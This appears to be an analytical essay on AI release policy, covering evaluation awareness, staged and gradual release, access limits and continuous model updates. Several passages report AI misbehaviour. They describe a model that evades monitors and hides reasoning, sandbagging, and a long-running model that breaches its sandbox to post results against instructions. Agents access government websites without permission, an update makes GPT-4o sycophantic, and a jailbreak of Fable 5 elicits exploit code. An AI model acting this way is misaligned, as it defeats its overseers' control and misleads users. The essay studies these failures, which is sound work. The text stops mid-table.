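A review can miss an ability because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better scaffolds and prompts may appear after the test. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on a generative model's abilities, and that if it found it had underestimated a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers while it looked for serious risks.

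Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at this than a frontier developer. Here it can also use evidence of how much its models have sped up its own researchers. This is sensible, but the evidence is available only after the model is in use.

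Tests on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved part-way through training, may also understate what the finished model can do. Anthropic gave two reasons for this in 2023. The checkpoint hasn't been through all the stages of fine-tuning, and its performance may not rise in step with compute during the run. Anthropic promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and relied on the 6-fold buffer to cover the remaining gap. For the most dangerous models, it thought it might have to give each checkpoint the full fine-tuning.

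Post-training each checkpoint before testing it probably takes much more compute than it used to. Suppose a reasoning model's post-training takes a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. Repeating it in full at six checkpoints would take 1.2 times the compute of pre-training. Developers will usually choose a shorter version, so the test will underestimate the finished model's abilities by an unknown amount. Testing during post-training is more informative because the model already has many of its final abilities, but by then the developer has paid for most of its training.

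### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of the company's alignment tests.

To tell how misleading their results are, testers need to know how often a model also suspects a test in ordinary use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.4% of cases. If it suspects one in only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 8% of them, or 20 times as often. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, the evaluation would be accurate.

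A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra could evade its monitors undetected when testers pushed it to. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. But Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought (the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read). If a later model's chain of thought mentions tests less often, testers won't know whether the model has become less suspicious that it is being tested or has only stopped writing its suspicions down.

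This makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the systems around a hacking test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the decoys. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say more clearly that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

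Testers can partly get around the problem with more realistic tasks. OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, and the company's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol. If testers suspect sandbagging, OpenAI's framework tells them to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

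If a model learns to recognise tests gradually, an early checkpoint may also show how it behaves before it can recognise them. Testers could give the same test to successive checkpoints and look for a point where misbehaviour drops just as mentions of testing increase. Such a drop would suggest that the model had learned to behave well only when it thought someone was watching. This would work best with many closely spaced checkpoints, which the original 2-fold trigger would have provided more often than any of the rules that replaced it.

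## Releasing models gradually to the public

Even careful testing misses some faults, and developers often discover them only when people use a model for real work. They release models gradually so that these faults do less damage. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of gradually stronger models and learns from how people use each one. In staged release, it releases a single model in steps, either offering weaker versions first or giving only some users access at first. OpenAI limited the first users of GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

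Real use reveals more faults than testing mainly because there is so much more of it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the public gives the model a million tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times on the first day. Other faults appear only when many copies of a model interact. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that the size of a group of AI agents can change what the group does, so testing each agent alone may not reveal the problem. A small first release could also miss faults of this kind.

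Gradual release also gives institutions practice in adapting to AI. A school that has coped with a chatbot that writes passable essays is better prepared for one that writes excellent ones. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people should experience the benefits and downsides of AI for themselves and work out what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low".

But only outsiders get the smaller steps. The developer may have had the strongest version all along, as OpenAI did in the best-known case.

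### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained in four sizes. It published only the smallest at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It released the other three over the next nine months.

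| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size relative to the previous release | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to publish the largest model because that model scored only slightly higher than the next largest.

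OpenAI used the time between releases to watch online forums for signs of misuse and to work with four outside research groups. In August, OpenAI said malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could still change its plans for the last release. One partner, a centre that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's monitoring found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged they would probably not have detected misuse by a skilled criminal group or a government.

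OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, people would have written about five out of six of the articles it flagged.

The waits became less useful as other developers caught up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The example had some influence on other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which took a similar approach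 with their text generator, GROVER.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights (its parameters), so it could not withdraw a version after releasing it, only decide not to publish the next one. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw a model, but only if nobody leaks them. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion while keeping the weights private, planning to publish them later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

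Outside testers may also hesitate to criticise a developer that decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the testers, so that nobody would lose access for sharing unflattering results.

### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that its handling of GPT-2 came from its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems, including GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, where developers learn how to make the next one safe by deploying the current one.

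Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned each time, without assuming that AGI would come suddenly. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof, because he thought that OpenAI, in its new account, treated concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

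The 2019 report mostly supports Brundage. The reasons it gives concern the misuse of GPT-2 itself, and it says that OpenAI used findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is almost exactly what OpenAI recommended in 2025. But the plan may not have been incremental from the start. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had at first withheld the full model and moved to "staged release" only in May.

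In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things the company has figured out. He may be too hard on the original decision, since a precaution against a harm with a 1 in 20 chance of happening can be worth taking even though it will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

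### Releasing checkpoints from one training run

GPT-2's four sizes were separate models. In April 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that a developer could take much smaller steps by deploying successive checkpoints of the same training run, creating "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He contrasted this with OpenAI's history of infrequent major upgrades.

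The checkpoints would share an architecture and most of their training data, so a fix for one should be more likely to work on the next than if the two models were unrelated. If the developer had already finished the training run, it could also check the later checkpoints, before releasing them, for faults that users had found in an early one.

The main difficulty is timing the releases. In the earlier example of a 100-day run with 100 times the last model's compute, each day of training uses as much compute as the last model's entire run. The new model therefore reaches 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the old model's compute on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If the developer released each checkpoint immediately, the public would get the first four upgrades in about two weeks. If it released one every 30 days from day 2, the finished model would come out on day 182, 82 days after training ended.

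| | Largest increase in compute between releases | Finished model released |
|---|---|---|
| One release at the end | 100-fold | Day 100 |
| Each checkpoint immediately | 2-fold | Day 100 |
| One checkpoint every 30 days | 2-fold | Day 182 |

These dates leave out post-training and safety tests, which the developer would have to repeat for each checkpoint. The 30-day schedule also leaves the developer with a much stronger model than the public has for almost three months. Its staff could use that model for research, so gradual release would make the steps smaller for the public but not for the company. A developer could avoid this by pausing training between releases, but would then have to find other work for its expensive chips.

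Developers already achieve some of what Brockman wanted by selling several post-trained versions of one pre-trained model, though the increases in capability between versions aren't always small.

### OpenAI's current policy

OpenAI still relies on iterative deployment. In "Our principles", from April 2026, Altman writes that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, which takes time. He says iterative deployment isn't the company's only safety strategy. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve a serious problem before going further.

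The 2025 statement had already allowed for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only tools and technologies the model had developed.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, goes beyond release decisions and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a reasonable worry about the first principle, since a developer could raise an evolving limit whenever it got in the way, but it is too harsh on the second, which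 could stop a developer if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's most detailed recent example of learning from use involved its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods, and that disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. When a limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

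Earlier models usually stopped at the edge of their sandbox, the restricted environment they worked in, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share some research results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the instructions for its benchmark task were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly. In other cases, each action looked acceptable alone, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

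OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing and step in.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

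This is good evidence that real use can reveal faults that tests miss. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI gave no rates and tried the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. Commenting on a later OpenAI model for Science Media Centre in September, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause, and that developers need evidence from beyond those tests.

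A similar problem did come back. In late September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI had evidently not solved the problem in July, but this time it held the model back before customers could use it.

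OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different safeguards for each stage. Models stay in sandboxes during research. OpenAI then tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use. When it releases them, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

### Who bears the risk

People who find a fault in a model by using it may also be harmed by that fault. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Baronchelli similarly objects that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knows sometimes fail.

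Baronchelli's comparison is decisive for faults the developer knows about, but it helps less with unknown faults, because carmakers also sell cars with defects that testing didn't reveal, and recall them later. A developer can defend releasing a model with unknown faults in the same way if it has tested the model properly, monitors how people use it and can withdraw it quickly. For this reason, Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks developers can responsibly take more risks with models whose weights they keep private.

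Withdrawing a model doesn't undo everything it has done, though. OpenAI quickly took down the results its long-running model had posted, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries credit that post, including one by a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The results were a harmless improvement in training methods, but stolen data or working attack software would have been just as hard to take back.

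The defence also depends on how much each model differs from the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, since some new systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. If so, the policy is least reliable for those systems, which are also the ones that need it most.

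### Competition and complacency

A release can also speed up the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" because it set off a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. Rivals can learn from a released model or train their own on its outputs. Developers who routinely release models as soon as they are ready also influence their competitors.

Suppose institutions need to prepare for a level of ability that is 24 months away. If developers release nothing until then, institutions have 24 months to prepare but no experience of weaker versions. If developers release models along the way, and the extra investment this attracts speeds up progress by a third, institutions get that experience but have only 18 months. A hospital that needs to see a threat before it can prepare may be better off with early releases. A legislature that already knows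 what law it wants, but needs two years to pass it, would be worse off.

Small releases can also make people complacent, because each harmless one makes the next seem safer, whether or not it is. Mowshowitz warns that people will react too late to exponential growth if they treat past success as a guarantee and wait for visible damage.

A run of harmless releases is also weaker evidence than it feels. If every release carried the same, independent risk of disaster, ten safe releases in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 26% per release:

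highest risk still plausible = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If the risk rises with capability, ten safe releases are even weaker evidence that the eleventh will be safe. Mowshowitz concludes that iterative deployment is useful only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. In 2025, he thought releasing models was helpful on balance and supported OpenAI's iterative deployment, but he suspected the company did it mainly for business reasons.

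### When staged release adds little

A staged release adds little if each new model is only slightly more capable than the ones already on sale, because someone who wants to misuse the new model could do nearly as well with an old one. Even with GPT-2, the version released after the final three-month wait scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility than the one before it. Staging is also less necessary if a developer's tests reliably reveal dangerous abilities and its monitoring reliably catches misuse.

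Gradual release matters more when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold or when the tests are poor. A developer could skip it for routine upgrades and use it when a model is close to a threshold or has an ability its predecessor lacked.

### Exposure as a source of resilience

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that trying to prevent every small failure can make society more fragile. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he compares exposure to weak models with building up an immune system. If weak models spread, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve. If a safety measure contains all such models and then fails, people with no experience of weaker models may face a very strong one.

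Cotra replied that this assumes defenders will keep up with attackers if they get enough practice, and that there will be a clear warning if they fall behind. Narayanan accepted both assumptions. Cotra doubted the first, partly because powerful misaligned AI systems might cooperate with one another, in which case people could not count on some of them to restrain the rest. Narayanan said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things.

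Narayanan's argument is strongest for harms that also occur in milder forms. A company can survive a clumsy phishing attack and train its staff to recognise a better one. Pandemics don't offer the same practice, and Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for one even without AI. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He would rather tighten controls on the necessary materials than pause AI development, but he could accept some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't use an open model instead.

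Defences also need time to develop. If the cybersecurity abilities of AI double every four months, as the UK government estimates, a hospital that updates its defences once a year will face an eightfold increase between updates. Monthly releases would divide that increase into twelve smaller steps, but the hospital would still update its defences only once a year.

People can become resilient only to models they encounter. Cotra worried most that companies would use their best systems mostly for AI research and put little effort into products until the systems were far more capable. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected AI to need real-world use to learn many tasks, but he supported rules that would reveal whether it was happening.

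## Making a model more capable versus giving more people access

A release can change what a model can do, what its developer permits it to do, and how many people can use it. Only a change in ability is a capability step. In the drug example, a medicine doesn't get stronger when supermarkets start selling it, but far more people take it, including some who shouldn't.

Price is part of access, since a cheaper model reaches people who could not afford the old one. Tools are harder to classify, because adding them to an existing product lets its users do more without further training of the model.

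### ChatGPT

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it expanded access far more than capability. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. Programmers had already been paying to use models from the same family for months, and members of the team later told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than those models. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had released another close relative, text-davinci-003, at 2 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), or about 2 cents for an 800-word school essay.

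ChatGPT was free and ran on a simple chat page. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, so people got useful answers without learning how to phrase a request. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. New York City's education department blocked it on school devices that month.

Limiting how much capability increases from one model to the next would hardly have affected this launch. Models could already write students' essays in the spring of 2022, most of a year earlier, but few students knew it, so the change was sudden for schools. To prepare for the next such change, an institution has to consider how existing models would affect it if they were free and easy to use.

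### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic did almost the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to organisations that could use it for defence. By Epoch AI's measurement, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

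Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, and wanted defenders to find the flaws first. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

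Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It wanted to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and then release models of Mythos Preview's class. It did so on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same underlying model with different permissions.

Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

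| Model | Underlying ability | Hacking requests | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Well above Opus 4.6, the next best Claude model | Answered | About 50 organisations at first | $25 / $125 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Similar to Mythos Preview or somewhat better | Answered | Project Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5 (June) | Same as Mythos 5 | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $10 / $50 |

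The capabilities available to the public therefore increased greatly in most subjects but, as long as the classifiers worked, not at all in hacking. Developers can use permissions to give different people different increases in capability from a single training run. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology safeguards off and the hacking safeguards still on.

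This burdens legitimate users. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8.

### Two interventions by the US government

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

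The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the researchers got Fable 5 to do something it wasn't permitted to do, but they didn't gain any ability that people lacked before. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government's testers could repeat the comparison.

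Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. The only technical change Anthropic described was to the safeguards, so the model that returned had the same abilities as the one considered too dangerous to sell on 12 June.

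Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) so that developers and governments can agree on when to act. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. That criterion is sensible because, under it, getting past the safeguards counts as serious only if the user gains significant capabilities that existing tools don't provide.

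Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI for a limited release of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

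OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune. It was at most partly voluntary, since the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration.

According to reports from the launch, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a list of approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) explained that the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, differ in power, speed and price. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, instead wrote that officials had forced OpenAI to split the model into restricted tiers. Anthropic did introduce access tiers in October,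 when it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocked requests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that this leaves the company less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of the model itself.

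K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general programming tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. On each task, the model got a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

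The removal therefore cut 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth of the step. Measured on the S-shaped curve for benchmark scores, the cut is a little over a quarter. The step from K3 was still very large. K3.1 Pro also remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on one coding test against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model probably kept both abilities because writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as debugging, so a developer that keeps the programming data also keeps much of the hacking ability.

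Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This sets a ceiling that rises whenever other developers release closed models better than the current best, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each Kimi model can be than the last.

Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own service first and gave itself 12 days to publish the weights, compared with the 11 it had planned for K3. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, produced their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before K3's weights were released. A short delay like this gives a developer one last chance to withhold the weights.

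### What each limit protects

Reducing an ability gives the broadest protection, because it applies to everyone who has the model, including the developer's own staff and anyone who steals it. A jailbreak cannot bring out an ability the model lacks. But once the weights are public, someone with enough cybersecurity data could presumably train the ability back in for much less than the original training cost.

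Limits on permissions and on the number of users protect against customers who would misuse the model. A rough formula shows how they work together:

successful misusers = users × share who try to misuse the model × share who get past the safeguards

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a strong hacking model for an attack. If 10,000 people have the model without safeguards, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one of them is an attacker. With 100 million users there would be about 1,000 attackers, and safeguards that stop 99% of them would leave 10. Safeguards this good make wide access much safer, but still not as safe as giving the model to only 10,000 people without safeguards. They may also stop far fewer than 99% of attackers, because one who finds a jailbreak can publish it for the other 999.

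Limiting access to a model also slows social disruption, which safeguards against misuse mostly don't do. For example, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests won't stop students from using a chatbot to write their essays. A high price or a waiting list would have given schools more time to adapt when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but it would also have kept out many people who found ChatGPT useful.

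These limits on customers do not make the increase in capability any smaller for the developer. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test had no customers to restrict, because it was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, as Nolan reported.

Restricting access to a model for a long time can even make the public's next step in capability larger, because the withheld improvements all arrive at once. Anthropic avoided some of that jump in 2026 because its best generally available model went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

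Access limits also lose much of their effect when someone else publishes a model that is about as good. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Epoch AI found that the gap across all abilities had averaged four months since January.

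AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks on which testers can safely run attacks. The models performed similarly, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, yet it still performed similarly to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders in June. Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights was 4 November, seven months after Anthropic first gave this class of model to a few dozen organisations.

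Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) had already argued in June that attackers could no longer be kept away from such abilities. He was right about the trend, but "moot" is too strong. A half-year delay is valuable if defenders use it, and the Glasswing partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about two months.

Getting the repairs to users in time is the harder part. When a software project publishes the code for a fix, an attacker can use it to work out the flaw before most users have the update. Epoch AI found in October that the model GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A defender who uses early access to a stronger model to find a flaw first gains little if attackers see the fix before users install it.

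## Models that are updated continuously

Most limits on capability steps compare one model with the next, so they need a point where the old model ends and the new one begins. A developer that changes its product every week may never reach such a point. If the product keeps its name, customers and regulators may not notice the changes.

Outside tests also have trouble keeping up. If a model were updated weekly, METR's time horizon for it would apply to a version that customers had stopped using one or two updates earlier.

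### What can change

A developer can retrain a model without renaming it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model in the following year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result.

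A developer can also update a model without changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before each conversation), connecting new tools, or adding a memory that saves notes from earlier conversations. Suppose a company uses a model to draft payments and then connects it to the company's bank account. The weights and the benchmark scores stay the same, but a mistake can now cost the company money. Memory is also hard to test, because testers can't check how a model will respond to notes it hasn't written yet.

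In continual learning, the weights keep changing as the model works, so two copies that start out identical can become different models. If 1,000 hospitals each have a copy that learns from local patients, testers can learn little about the other 999 copies by testing one. Continual learning is also technically difficult, because training on new material tends to damage what a model learned before.

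Continual learning had not replaced separate releases by December 2026. The leading developers still sold named versions, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though they may be further along with models they have not released. Released models already learn from use, but in batches. One GPT-4o update, for example, used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI could test the result before releasing it. With true continual learning, there may be no pause for testing.

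### Fifteen updates of 10%

Small updates add up quickly because each one builds on the last. If every update raises effective compute by a share g, then after n updates

total growth = (1 + g)^n

If each update increases a model's effective compute by 10%, fifteen updates increase it about 4.2-fold (1.1¹⁵). Suppose a rule requires full safety tests after a 4-fold increase. If testers compared each version only with the one before, none of the fifteen updates would come close to triggering the tests. A developer with weekly updates would pass the 4-fold threshold in under four months, and after a year its model would have 142 times the effective compute it started with.

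That would be extremely fast, but the updates don't need to be as large as 10%. Anthropic's old estimate of 35-fold growth a year is equivalent to about 7% a week, so a developer on that trend could make all its progress in weekly updates that each look like routine maintenance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely changing what it can do. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that it expected to be fairly subtle and therefore didn't announce in advance. The new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

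OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal from users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

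Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 60 out of a total of 100, and a developer wants to add three new signals with a weight of 20 each. When the developer tests them one at a time, the main signal still makes up half of the total (60 out of 120). With all three added, its share falls to 37.5% (60 out of 160), even though its weight hasn't changed.

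The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update on the basis of the test results and the users' response. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

A limit on capability steps would almost certainly have allowed this update. OpenAI didn't publish a measure of how much more capable the new version was, but nothing in its account suggests a large gain. The company concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results look good.

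### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to account for accumulated updates is to compare each version with a fixed earlier model, as Anthropic's former 4-fold trigger did. The table shows how four possible rules would apply to a developer that updates its model weekly, with growth measured in effective compute.

| Rule | Updates of 2% a week | Updates of 10% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests after 4-fold growth since the previous version | Never triggered | Never triggered |
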